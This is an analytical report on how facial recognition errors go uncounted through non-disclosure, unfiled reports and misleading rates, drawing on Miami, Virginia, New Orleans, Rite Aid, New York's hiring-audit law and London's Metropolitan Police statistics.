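Miami had unusually good data. Its 2,500 searches contributed to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions, but only about one in 16 of the people arrested, roughly a dozen, learned that police had used the technology. The problem may be somewhat smaller than this suggests, because officers sometimes used the software to find the social media accounts of a suspect they had already identified, and the reporters could not contact everyone. Even so, Miami's state attorney said that police had not told her office in the vast majority of cases. Police and prosecutors promised to disclose more, but prosecutors would not commit to reviewing the 186 cases, so a false match behind any of those arrests may stay hidden.

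An innocent person can sometimes get free without disclosure. Richardson's timesheets would have cleared him however police had found him. Police arrested Quran Reid over purse purchases in Louisiana, and he got out after six days when his lawyer pointed out that Reid had a mole and the man in the image did not. The detective's affidavit had attributed the lead to a "credible source", and Reid learned about the facial recognition from his lawyer after days in jail. If he had never learned of it, his case could have ended as an ordinary mistaken identification, and nobody would have counted it as a facial recognition error.

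Disclosure matters more when the defendant has a weak alibi and a witness has picked them out of a line-up. Without disclosure, the identification looks like independent evidence. Once defence lawyers know that software chose the face, they can argue that the witness was bound to find it familiar. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the known wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind.

Defendants may not be able to test a match if they are told only that police used facial recognition. In New Jersey, lawyers for Francisco Arteaga, accused of an armed robbery in 2019, asked for the software's error rate, the full list of candidates and the qualifications of the person who had picked him from it. The list could reveal that other people scored as highly as he did. An appeals court ruled in 2023 that he was entitled to information of this kind, but the New York police, who had run the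 search, refused to provide it. Prosecutors reduced the charges. Arteaga, who had by then spent four years in jail awaiting trial, maintained his innocence but pleaded guilty so that he could return to his children. Because of the plea, the court never had to decide whether the match was right.

Since the *Miles* ruling, New Jersey defendants no longer have to fight to learn that police ran a facial recognition search. Elsewhere, courts disagree about whether the constitutional duty to share favourable evidence covers the result of such a search. Several police departments told the *Post* that they don't have to disclose a result because it is only a lead. This argument depends on officers finding other evidence before they make an arrest.

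For its January 2025 investigation, the *Post* obtained arrest records from 40 departments, 23 of which gave enough detail to judge whether police had independent evidence linking the people arrested to the crime. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without any such evidence, Biometric Update reports. The figure counts departments that did this at least once, so it does not measure the share of arrests that lacked such evidence. In six of the eight wrongful arrests then known, police had failed to check an alibi, according to the *Post* figures quoted in Slashdot's *Arrested by AI*. The newspaper warned that the eight were probably a small sample, because most departments don't have to disclose their use of the software, according to Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025).

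An officer who neither corroborates nor discloses a match removes the two checks most likely to reveal an error. In the formula, *d* then falls close to zero, and the agency's record appears free of errors.

Telling the judge who issues the warrant how police identified a suspect could expose some errors before anyone goes to jail. Osorio, the man arrested in Kentucky, was accused of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective. In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, let the case proceed, ruling that police cannot arrest someone on an uncorroborated AI result. Meredith saw "good reason" to think no judge would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective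 denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not decide whether he is liable.

None of this helps count errors that don't lead to an arrest, because a person whom detectives investigate and then rule out gets no lawyer and no disclosure.

### Untracked alerts at Rite Aid

Live facial recognition, which London's police use, should make errors much easier to count, since a quick identity check in the street usually shows whether an alert was correct. If a force logs every stop, *d* should be close to one for the alerts that officers act on. Alerts they ignore remain unchecked, and wanted people whom the system fails to recognise go unrecorded.

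Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, could have collected this information but mostly did not. It used live facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The system sent alerts to employees' phones, often with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of failing to prevent harm to shoppers. Rite Aid settled, so the details come from allegations that no court has tested at trial.

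The FTC's 2023 complaint says that Rite Aid's first system could not record whether an alert was right. A later system let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match", and company policy required them to enter an outcome for every alert. Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees entered no outcome for about two thirds of alerts, and Rite Aid did not enforce the policy. They still recorded thousands of false alerts in those eight months. The FTC concluded that the company could not track its false positives or judge how accurate the system was in use.

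Rite Aid employees often didn't make the quick identity check that makes live systems easier to monitor. The company did not require them to look at anyone's identification. They were supposed to call out the name on the watchlist entry, but most entries had no name. If a wrongly matched customer left when told to, the evidence of the error would leave with her. She would also have struggled to complain about the system, because the company told employees not to reveal that it existed.

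Some people complained anyway. One mother told the company that employees had stopped and searched her 11-year-old daughter over a false alert, and that she had missed work because the girl was so distressed. In another incident, employees called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a photograph of, in their words, "a white lady with blonde hair".

The FTC found other signs of error in the data that Rite Aid did have. More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the watchlist. Over 2,000 came so soon after an alert for the same person in a distant city that one individual could not plausibly have caused both. One photograph from a store in the Bronx generated more than 1,000 alerts in about two months, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of these, all as "Bad Match".

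This method doesn't require anyone to determine whether each alert was correct, so it can find errors that employees failed to log. Police could adapt it to stored-image searches by flagging candidates who live far from the crime. Dillon, Richardson, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams would all have been flagged. Distance doesn't prove that a match is false, since criminals travel, but a supervisor could use it to decide which leads to check first. The method would miss a false match to someone who lived nearby.

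The proposed settlement would bar Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and require it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. Before using any other automated biometric security system, Rite Aid would have to set up a programme to monitor its risks, according to The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on health privacy. It would have to stop using any system whose risks it could not control. The order also needed approval from the court handling the company's bankruptcy.

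The order also addresses the secrecy that had kept customers from reporting errors. The FTC says Rite Aid must notify people when it adds them to a biometric watchlist and when it acts against them because of an alert. A shopper who knows why an employee approached her can object that she is not the person in the photograph, and the company must then investigate her complaint and reply in writing.

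## Why required reports are not filed

Police may file no reports even when a law specifies exactly what they must report. In 2023, Virginia began letting its police use facial recognition on condition that they publish data about it every year. When the state reviewed the first two years, it found that no department had reported using the technology.

### Virginia's twelve items

In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or deploying facial recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it, according to the Virginia Public Access Project (2021). An act of 2022 gave them that permission until 1 July 2026, with reporting duties attached. Under the law, which the Virginia State Police and Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Facial Recognition Technology Guide for Agency Reporting Requirements* (2023) quotes, an agency that used the technology had to record or report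 twelve things:

1. a complete history of each user's queries
2. the total number of queries
3. how many queries returned a list of possible candidates
4. how many times an examiner offered police a lead
5. how many cases closed because of such a lead
6. the types of crime under investigation
7. the kind of image database searched
8. demographic information on the people whose images police searched for
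9. any other bodies with which the agency shared facial recognition data
10. every instance of unauthorised access
11. the vendor and its algorithms
12. any outside tests of those algorithms, including differences between demographic groups

Official documents differ on how many of these twelve items the public should see. The statute requires police to publish ten, leaving out the query history and the bodies that shared the data. The guide exempts only the query history, and the state's later review describes all twelve as public.

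No item records whether a match was correct. The count of closed cases comes closest. Under the guide's interpretation of that item, agencies were to report for every query whether police had confirmed, when the case closed, that the person offered as a lead was involved. The possible answers were yes, no or still active. According to the guide, this question was used because the effect of a match cannot be separated from the other evidence in a case. Agencies would then send the records to the Department of Criminal Justice Services, with the race, ethnicity and gender of the person in the probe image.

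Those answers could have helped the state find false matches. Suppose a department's examiners offered 20 leads in a year, of which police confirmed eight, five belonged to cases that were still open, and seven were never confirmed. An auditor could pull the files on those seven. Some would concern the right person, whom police could not tie to the crime, and others would be false matches. The public totals would show only 20 leads and eight closures, so an outside reader could not tell those seven leads from the five in open cases.

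The guide also defines a query as all the searches for one person on one day. A detective who tries four photographs of the same suspect in an afternoon has made one query, so the published total can understate how often police used the software.

### Two years without a report

Virginia law required police to report their 2023 use of facial recognition by 1 April 2024, and their 2024 use by 1 April 2025. It also required the state's Department of Criminal Justice Services to analyse the results. In *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (November 2025), the department said it had checked its inbox, police websites and police social media accounts, and found no local or campus department that had reported any use in either year.

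The department then surveyed 199 police departments to ask why. Of the 154 that gave usable answers, three said they had used facial recognition during those two years. Two had not reported it because the searches concerned ongoing investigations. The third did not know that it had to report.

The legislature had asked for recommendations on accuracy across demographic groups, training, data storage, the use of a second examiner and ways to reduce bias. The department made none because it had no data. It also did not recommend a way to obtain the missing reports, although three departments had just explained why they had not filed them.

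It accepted the two departments' explanation about ongoing investigations, but the exemption looks narrower than that explanation implies. The statute lets police withhold information from *public* disclosure if releasing it could compromise a particular investigation. It does not clearly excuse them from publishing everything else, such as the vendor's name, or from sending records to the state under a confidentiality agreement. A department that ran only one search in a year might worry that even a total of "1" would alert a suspect, though the risk seems small when the report names no case. The law also sets no date by which police must publish what they withheld, so they can keep withholding it after the investigation ends.

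The statute's penalties apply to individual users. An operator who runs a search for an unauthorised reason commits a misdemeanour and loses their job after a second offence. The same section sets no penalty for a police chief who fails to publish the annual report.

### How many departments really used it

An innocent explanation for the missing reports is that almost no department in Virginia used facial recognition, and the survey mostly supports this. Of the 154 departments, 151 said they had not used it, and 132 of those had never considered it. When asked why, 67 cited a lack of money and 57 had no particular reason. Only eight mentioned difficulty with the state's policy or its reporting guide, so the paperwork does not seem to have deterred most departments.

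The Virginia State Police, who did file, also reported no use. They owned a system until March 2024 but ran no queries on it in 2022, 2023 or 2024. In their most recent report, *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025*, they again reported zero queries and said they had discontinued the old system and not replaced it.

None of the three Virginia departments that admitted using the technology had filed a report. Three is too few for a reliable filing rate, but it is enough to show that a missing report did not always mean a department had nothing to report. The survey supports the explanation that other departments had nothing to report. Without it, the state would have known only that it had received no reports.

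The survey could also have missed some users. It has no usable answer from 45 of the 199 departments, and whoever filled in the form may not have known what the detectives were doing. Detectives in Norfolk, Virginia, had earlier tried Clearview AI while the mayor and most other city leaders knew nothing about it, according to Government Technology's *Norfolk, Va., PD Used Facial Recognition, Not Even Officials Knew*.

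The same state department, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, already had another list to check. In autumn 2024, as a separate law required, it asked every law enforcement agency which surveillance tools the agency had procured. Its *Summary Report on Surveillance Technology Equipment Procured by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* shows that seven of the 275 agencies that replied said they had procured facial recognition. The department had made facial recognition a separate item on the form specifically to help with the other reporting duty, but its 2025 review does not mention those seven agencies.

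The seven agencies may have a good explanation. Some may have bought a system and left it unused, as the State Police did for at least two years. Others may be sheriffs' offices, which had to complete the 2024 inventory but were not among the police departments surveyed in 2025. Sheriffs can use the technology, since the Virginia Department of General Services' *Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms* (2025) is addressed to them as well as to police chiefs. A few phone calls to the agencies would probably have shown whether either explanation was right.

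Facial recognition use in Virginia was probably rare in 2023 and 2024 but was starting to spread by the time the review came out. Police in Bristol, a city of under 20,000 people, launched a programme in June 2025, using Clearview through an account with the data company LexisNexis. Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept. launches facial recognition program under strict oversight* reports that Bristol published its policy and agreed to send the state annual data. The policy lets people harmed by a wrong identification complain and requires the department to investigate within 30 days. Another 26 departments told the state they might consider the technology within two years.

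Virginia's facial recognition reporting duty lapsed before most police agencies could have had anything to report. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* lists the 2022 act among the laws expiring on 1 July 2026. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows the 2021 ban for campus police returning on that date in place of the reporting rules. Local police should be back under the same ban, since the 2022 act had displaced it for them as well. The State Police duty, in the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, had the same end date.

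Nobody now has to publish the report due in April 2027, which would have covered use between January and June 2026. Usage reports may still be needed even if everyone obeys the ban, because it covers purchase and deployment, and it is unclear whether asking another agency to run a search counts as either. One department told the state that it had not looked into buying a system because "we have access through partner agencies if the need should arise."

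### New Orleans and the private cameras

New Orleans police did file reports, and for a while the reports worked fairly well. The city had reason to insist on them. The council banned facial recognition in 2020 after police admitted hiding their use of it from the council for years (EPIC, 2022). An early draft of the ban would also have required regular reports on every part of the city's surveillance system, but the final version omitted that requirement (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance*, 2020).

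In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the New Orleans council voted 4–2 to let police request facial recognition searches when investigating violent crimes (Police Magazine, 2022). Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation* describes the ordinance's conditions. Police had to send still images to a state intelligence centre, where staff would run the search and more than one person would review the result. Police could not arrest anyone on a match alone or use live facial recognition. They had to report to the council every quarter.

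A year later, the council's consultant, AH Datalytics, found that New Orleans police had used facial recognition 13 times between 1 October 2022 and 1 July 2023, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). Five searches produced a possible identity, but two of those were "bad matches", and none of the 13 led to an arrest.

These figures are more informative than anything Washington, Maryland or Massachusetts requires, because they include the errors. A council member could work out that two of 13 searches, or two of five suggested identities, had pointed to the wrong person. The searches are too few to give a reliable long-run error rate, but the figures show that officers found false matches and recorded them.

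Journalists then obtained the underlying records. Politico's *‘Wholly ineffective and pretty obviously racist’* found that about a year of searches had rarely been associated with arrests and that police had disproportionately used the technology on Black people. Politico published case reports for three false matches, including one from the search for a gunman in November 2022. The police did not answer questions about the statistics but argued that the absence of arrests based solely on a match showed that investigators had looked for corroborating evidence. That is a fair point about the cases in the records. Eugene Green, the council member who had introduced the ordinance, told Politico that solving one crime in ten years without abuse would be a victory for the city.

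Meanwhile, the police were receiving facial recognition results from Project NOLA, a crime prevention nonprofit that runs a private network of more than 5,000 cameras in the city, about 200 of them with facial recognition. From early 2023, partway through the nine months that the consultant's report covered, Project NOLA sent live alerts to officers' phones when a camera flagged someone on its watchlist. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed the arrangement that May, after it had run for two years, and found no known precedent in a major American city.

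None of it appeared in the quarterly reports, according to Biometric Update. Project NOLA claimed on Facebook that its facial recognition and cameras played a part in at least 34 arrests, but eWeek, summarising the *Post*'s findings, notes that the figure is hard to verify. The organisation has no formal contract with the city, so it does not have to disclose its cases, and most officers did not mention the technology in their police reports.

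The account that the council read in 2023, which listed 13 searches and no arrests, therefore described only the smaller of two systems, although it appeared complete. Nobody has published how many faces the private cameras scanned or how many false alerts they sent, so the two false matches that the council knew about may have been a small part of the total.

Whether the police broke the law is in dispute. The *Post* wrote that the practice may have violated the city's rules. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that it did, because the ordinance did not permit live facial recognition from a third party. Bryan Lagarde, who runs Project NOLA, says he was open about the technology from the start. That may well be true, but his openness does not add the alerts to the police's report to the council.

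The alerts officially stopped in April 2025, about two months after the *Post* began asking for public records about them, according to Newser's *New Orleans is peppered with facial recognition cameras*. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick credited one of her captains with raising the problem. By July the council was considering an ordinance to authorise live facial recognition, which EPIC's *Project Dystopia* opposed. In 2026 the ACLU said emails obtained by an activist indicated the programme was still running despite the claimed pause.

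### Hiring software in New York City

The same problem occurs among private employers under New York City's Local Law 144. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for a job or promotion. An employer using this software must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it on them.

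The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool advances 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not forbid a low one.

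In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

The study found no audit for about 95% of the employers, but it could not establish how many of them were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, such as a manager's judgement. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV can decide that its tool falls outside the law, and it doesn't have to tell anyone that it has done so. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but about 9% if half of them did. The study's title refers to this situation,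 in which a missing report cannot show whether an employer has broken the law.

Discretion can also distort the reports that do appear. Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that even-handed, but an employer that commissions an audit and dislikes the result has an obvious reason to reconsider whether the law applies to it, or to drop the tool. The public would then see mainly the good results.

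The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, largely by responding to complaints. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025, found that the department had received only two complaints about these tools. One reason was that callers had trouble reaching the department. When the auditors placed test calls to the city's 311 helpline, staff sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place.

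The law relies on rejected applicants to complain when an employer doesn't tell them that software scored them, but they usually find out only if the employer tells them. Employers that don't disclose the scoring are therefore the least likely to attract a complaint, and a better helpline would not have fixed this.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of the 17 might be lawful, because the rules leave so much to the employer's discretion. But the gap suggests that the department's checks were too shallow, and that two complaints in a city of more than eight million people were no evidence that employers were complying.

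### Ignorance of the duty and nil returns

Agencies that do not know about the reporting rules, like the Virginia department, are the easiest non-filers to deal with. A regulator could write to every agency each year and require a reply, including a "nil return" from any agency that did not use the technology. An agency that receives a form with a deadline can hardly claim later that it did not know it had to report.

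Virginia's guide told agencies with no facial recognition queries to send an email reading "No Query Data", so that the state would not mistake them for non-compliant users. But this applied only to agencies that had already notified the state that they intended to use the technology. Departments using it without having told the state were the most likely to be overlooked, and they did not have to send anything.

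Missing reports would be much easier to investigate if every agency had to file a return, even when it had nothing to report. Both of Virginia's surveys had response rates of about 82%. If the same share of its 199 police departments had answered a compulsory form, the state would have had about 36 departments left to follow up with. Under the actual rules, none of the 199 filed anything, so the state could not tell from the filings which departments had nothing to report and which had failed to report. A department that did not use the technology would only have to send an email or fill in a one-page form, much like the one that the State Police already complete.

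Some nil returns would be wrong, because a chief could lie or could sign without knowing that a detective had a trial account. But signing gives the chief a reason to ask the detectives first, and a false statement is easier to prove and punish than a failure to file a form that nobody requested.

### Exemptions that cover too much

The two Virginia departments with ongoing investigations had a legitimate interest in protecting them. The remedy is to let police withhold the details of a case but not the fact that a search took place. Each department could have published a report listing its vendor, the number of queries and the words "details withheld", and sent the full record to the state in confidence.

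Police should also have to claim the exemption in writing, so that the regulator can count how often they use it. The exemption should expire when the case closes or after a fixed period, whichever comes first, with an extension if the police can justify one. Without an end date, nothing prompts a department to go back and publish the report. The case against the person arrested may have failed by then, which would make the report more useful but the department less willing to write it.

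### Use through a third party

Requiring police to file a report even when they had no searches to declare would not have exposed the live alerts in New Orleans if the form had asked only about searches they ran themselves. Police who get a result from another agency or group, as Fargo police did from West Fargo in the Lipps case, can say more or less truthfully that they did not use facial recognition.

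Virginia's guide had a gap of this kind. It made the agency that ran a query responsible for recording it, and asked that agency to name whoever had requested it. This avoids counting one search twice, and it works when both agencies are Virginia police forces. But if a Virginia detective asks a federal programme or an out-of-state force to run the search, that agency doesn't have to report it to Virginia. The later survey explicitly covered such arrangements, so some of the three departments that admitted using facial recognition may have been relying on someone else's system.

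The remedy is to require a report when an agency receives a result, as well as when it runs a search. Virginia has since done this for its inventory of surveillance tools. In 2024, agencies had to list only what they had procured. After a 2025 amendment, the Code of Virginia requires them to list everything they "used, accessed, or procured", including technology that belongs to another agency, a private business or an individual. An arrangement like Project NOLA's would belong on that list. The inventory records only that an agency had access to a tool, so it cannot replace the lapsed reports on queries and leads, but the state can use it to find out whom to ask about them.

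Suppliers could provide a second check. If Clearview, LexisNexis and private camera networks had to give the regulator a list of the police forces they served, the regulator could compare it with the forces' own returns and identify any force that filed a nil return while holding an active account. The regulator could also use suppliers' logs to find trial accounts that a chief knew nothing about.

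### Discretion over who is covered

Local Law 144 leaves each employer to judge how much weight its recruiters give to a score, and nobody outside the company can observe that weight. A regulator can check compliance far more easily if the duty depends on a plain fact, such as whether software scored or ranked the applicants. Employers could reasonably object that a definition this wide might cover a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience, and make a small firm pay for a useless audit.

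One way around this is to separate the duty to declare from the duty to audit. Any employer that used scoring software would have to say so in a short public filing. An employer that considered its tool exempt would give its reason there, such as that recruiters read every application and use the score only to decide which to read first. Most would then need to do nothing more. The regulator would have a list of claimed exemptions to test, and researchers repeating the study of 391 employers could tell those that claimed an exemption from those that said nothing.

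Declarations would also make it harder to hide a bad audit by reclassifying the tool. If an employer published an audit one year and claimed an exemption for the same software the next, anyone comparing the two filings could ask what had changed.

### Enforcement that waits for complaints

Complaints work reasonably well when the person harmed can see what happened, but they are a poor way to find missing disclosures, in hiring and elsewhere. A council, for example, has no reason to question a quarterly filing that looks complete.

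Regulators therefore need to inspect some deployers without waiting for a complaint. Inspecting a random sample would show roughly how common non-filing is. Regulators could also target places where two records conflict, such as Virginia, where seven agencies had procured a system but there were no local reports. The Comptroller's results suggest that the quality of these inspections matters as much as their number.

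Heavier fines alone would do little to increase reporting, because an employer that expects nobody to check can ignore a fine of any size. New York can already fine an employer up to $1,500 for each repeat violation, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year of it could in theory cost more than $500,000.

Inspectors also have to compare what a deployer filed with what happened, because a report can arrive on time and still omit the most important fact. Cruise's 2023 report on a robotaxi crash, for example, left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. For police, this means checking a sample of case files to see how each suspect's name first came up. In New Orleans in 2024, an inspector might not have found this in the officers' reports, because most of them left out the facial recognition alerts. The inspector would have had a better chance of finding it by asking the arresting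 officers or looking at the alerts on their phones.

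## What published error counts can and cannot show

Even a complete report, filed on time, can mislead readers who don't know which conclusions its numbers support. London's Metropolitan Police is a useful example because it publishes both its false alerts and the number of faces its cameras scan. In the year to September 2025, its live facial recognition system scanned more than three million faces and wrongly flagged ten people, according to *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025), a press release on its annual report. The system raised 2,077 alerts in all, according to *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025).

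In November 2026 that was still the only annual report the Metropolitan Police listed on its website. But the force also keeps a running log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), with a row for each deployment from 6 January to 16 October. The rows add up to 17 false alerts, about 2,880 alerts and about 4.65 million faces.

### Two rates from the same errors

| | Year to September 2025 | January to mid-October 2026 |
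| --- | --- | --- |
| Faces scanned | Over 3 million | About 4.65 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | About 2,880 |
| False alerts | 10 | 17 |
| False alerts per face scanned | 0.0003% (1 in 300,000) | 0.0004% (1 in 273,000) |
| False alerts as a share of all alerts | 0.48% (1 in 208) | 0.59% (1 in 169) |

The Met's "false alert rate" is the number of false alerts per face scanned, which measures a passer-by's risk of being flagged by mistake. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false. In the 2025 figures, that share is about 1,400 times the rate per face.

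The same error count can give very different error rates, depending on whether it is divided by faces scanned or by alerts. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police's trial of live facial recognition at some of London's busiest railway stations had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones. The trial's false alert rate per face was slightly lower than the Met's, but 100% of its alerts were wrong. Police could therefore truthfully report near-perfect accuracy while Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, truthfully reported total failure. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that by September the trial had scanned over 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and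 no arrests that came directly from the technology.

The rates diverge because they depend on different people. If *F* is the number of false alerts and *T* the number of correct ones, then

share of alerts that are false = *F* / (*F* + *T*)

*F* grows with the number of strangers who walk past the camera, and *T* with the number of people on the watchlist who do. If nobody on the Met's watchlist had passed its cameras in 2025, the force would have had ten alerts, all of them false, and its false alert rate per face scanned would still have been 1 in 300,000.

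The Met had roughly one correct alert for every 1,450 faces. At that rate, the rail police should have had more than 200 correct alerts by June. Either very few people on their watchlist used those stations or the system failed to recognise those who did, and the published counts don't show which.

The same arithmetic complicates comparisons over time. The local news site SW Londoner calculated from deployment records that the false share of the Met's alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Better software probably explains much of this. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports tests of the Met's system for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. At its default threshold, the software wrongly flagged about one person in 6,000, against one in 1,000 for earlier versions, even though the new test assumed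 a larger watchlist. But a force could also cut the false share by moving its cameras to places where more wanted people walk past, without changing the risk to everyone else.

The Met made 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts in the same year, so 54% of alerts did not lead to an arrest. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, a critic of the Met, told the BBC that most of the people flagged "were not wanted for arrest" (*No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, 2025). Most of the alerts that led to no arrest were still correct. The watchlist includes people such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop just to check that they are obeying court conditions.

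None of these rates shows how much harm an error did. The Met says it arrested nobody because of a false alert in the period covered by the 2025 report. Of the ten people, it says, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for under five minutes. In February 2024, before that period began, officers stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge after a false alert. SW Londoner reported that they held him for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. His case counts as one false alert, the same as that of someone who walked on without noticing anything.

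Even the count depends on the dates chosen. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, a Metropolitan Police statement on a legal challenge that failed in 2026, the commissioner reported 12 false alerts for "last year", again from more than three million faces. He was probably counting the calendar year.

### Alerts that nobody confirmed

In its 2026 log, the Met divides both true and false alerts into confirmed and unconfirmed. It lists about 50 unconfirmed true alerts and no unconfirmed false ones. In an unconfirmed alert, officers presumably never identified the person, perhaps because they lost them in the crowd. If so, the Met has counted every doubtful alert as true, which favours the system.

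If all 50 were wrong, the false share of alerts in 2026 would be about 2.3% instead of 0.6%. A careful reader would quote that range, although the true figure is probably much nearer the bottom, since officers who did check an alert nearly always found it correct.

The log also has minor mistakes. Four rows leave some alerts unclassified, including all seven from Bromley on 29 September. The log gives the false alert rate at Uxbridge on 1 October as 0.00008%, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%. These mistakes hardly change the totals, and outsiders can find them only because the Met publishes figures for each deployment separately.

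The log has no column for missed matches. Mansfield measured these by sending volunteers past the cameras, and the system recognised 89% of them at the default threshold of 0.6. The Met uses a stricter threshold of 0.64, so it should expect to miss at least one in nine of the people it is looking for who pass its cameras.

### How much ten events can show

Ten false alerts in a year is partly a matter of luck. With the same cameras, crowds and software, the next year might bring seven or fourteen. When rare events occur independently, statisticians describe this luck with the Poisson distribution. If the long-run average is λ events a year, the chance of seeing exactly *k* in one year is

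P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

The usual 95% interval covers the averages that could plausibly have produced the observed count. If the true average were 4.8 false alerts a year, a year with ten or more would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 18.4, a year with ten or fewer would be just as rare. Ten observed false alerts are therefore compatible with a long-run average of about 5 to 18 a year, or between about 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 160,000 faces.

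The Met's false alerts rose by 70%, from 10 in the 2025 report to 17 in the 2026 log, which covers a shorter period. Most of the increase came from using the system more, since the number of faces scanned rose by about 55%. The rate per million faces went from 3.3 (interval 1.6 to 6.1) to 3.7 (interval 2.1 to 5.9), which is no evidence of a change. The watchlist also grew by about 10% between January and October 2026, which would by itself push the rate up slightly.

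The Poisson interval can be too narrow because false alerts are not always independent. Someone who closely resembles a person on the watchlist may trigger an alert on every walk past the camera. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of another company's system, recorded 21 false alerts from only ten people at one setting and seven from three people at a stricter setting. The Met's ten false alerts in 2025 involved ten different people, so repeat alerts should be a smaller problem there.

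A count of zero also needs an interval. On 30 August 2026, the Met's cameras on Kensington Park Road raised 40 alerts, all of them correct according to the log. Under a common shortcut called the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* when *n* trials produce no errors. For 40 alerts that is 7.5%, more than 15 times the false share in the Met's annual report. The absence of errors that day therefore can't show that the system was more accurate there than elsewhere in London.

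### Eight of the ten were Black

According to the BBC, eight of the ten people the Met's system wrongly flagged in the 2025 report were Black. Chaggar called the 80% figure "disturbing". The Met replied that it was based on "a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant".

Because the sample is small, the standard 95% interval around eight out of ten runs from 44% to 97%. That is too wide to support 80% as a precise figure, but it does suggest that Black people are the subject of at least 44% of the system's false alerts in the long run. Whether that share is disproportionate depends on how many of the people scanned were Black, which the Met has not published.

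The table shows how the results change with the missing number. The middle column compares the rate of false alerts per Black person scanned with the rate for everyone else. The last column gives the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people if all faces scanned were equally likely to trigger one.

| Black share of faces scanned | Rate for Black people relative to others | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
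| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 16 times | 0.01% |
| 30% | 9 times | 0.2% |
| 40% | 6 times | 1% |
| 50% | 4 times | 5% |
| 80% | Equal | 68% |

Chance would be a very poor explanation if Black people made up a fifth of those scanned, but a barely plausible one if they made up half. The Met's claim of no significant difference can therefore hold only if Black people made up a high share of those scanned or the Met used a different statistical comparison.

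The share of Black people among those scanned may well exceed their share of London's population. The London Assembly (2026) published research by Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member, who found that the Met made over half of its deployments in areas where Black people form a larger share of the population than across London. But an area's residents are a poor guide to who walks past a camera there. At Tottenham Court Road in central London, the Met scanned almost 56,000 faces in one day in April 2026, and most of those people probably lived elsewhere.

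Measuring the share directly is awkward, because the Met deletes the biometric data of people who don't trigger an alert, and few people would want it to classify every passer-by by race. Instead, observers could record the apparent ethnicity of a random sample of passers-by at some deployments, without keeping images. A sample of 1,000 would estimate the share to within about three percentage points, if the observers judged correctly and the deployments were typical. That would be accurate enough to choose between the rows of the table.

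A difference in rates would still not prove that the software was at fault. If the watchlist contains many Black people, Black passers-by are compared with more faces that resemble their own, so they will trigger more false alerts even if the software treats every comparison equally. Knowing the cause would help an engineer decide what to fix, but it would make no difference to the people officers stopped.

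The absolute risk is small under any of these assumptions. If 20% of the faces were Black, about 1 in 75,000 scans of a Black person produced a false alert, compared with 1 in 1.2 million for everyone else. Errors can be both rare and unequally distributed, though the Met tends to cite their rarity and its critics the disparity.

### How the threshold moves the count

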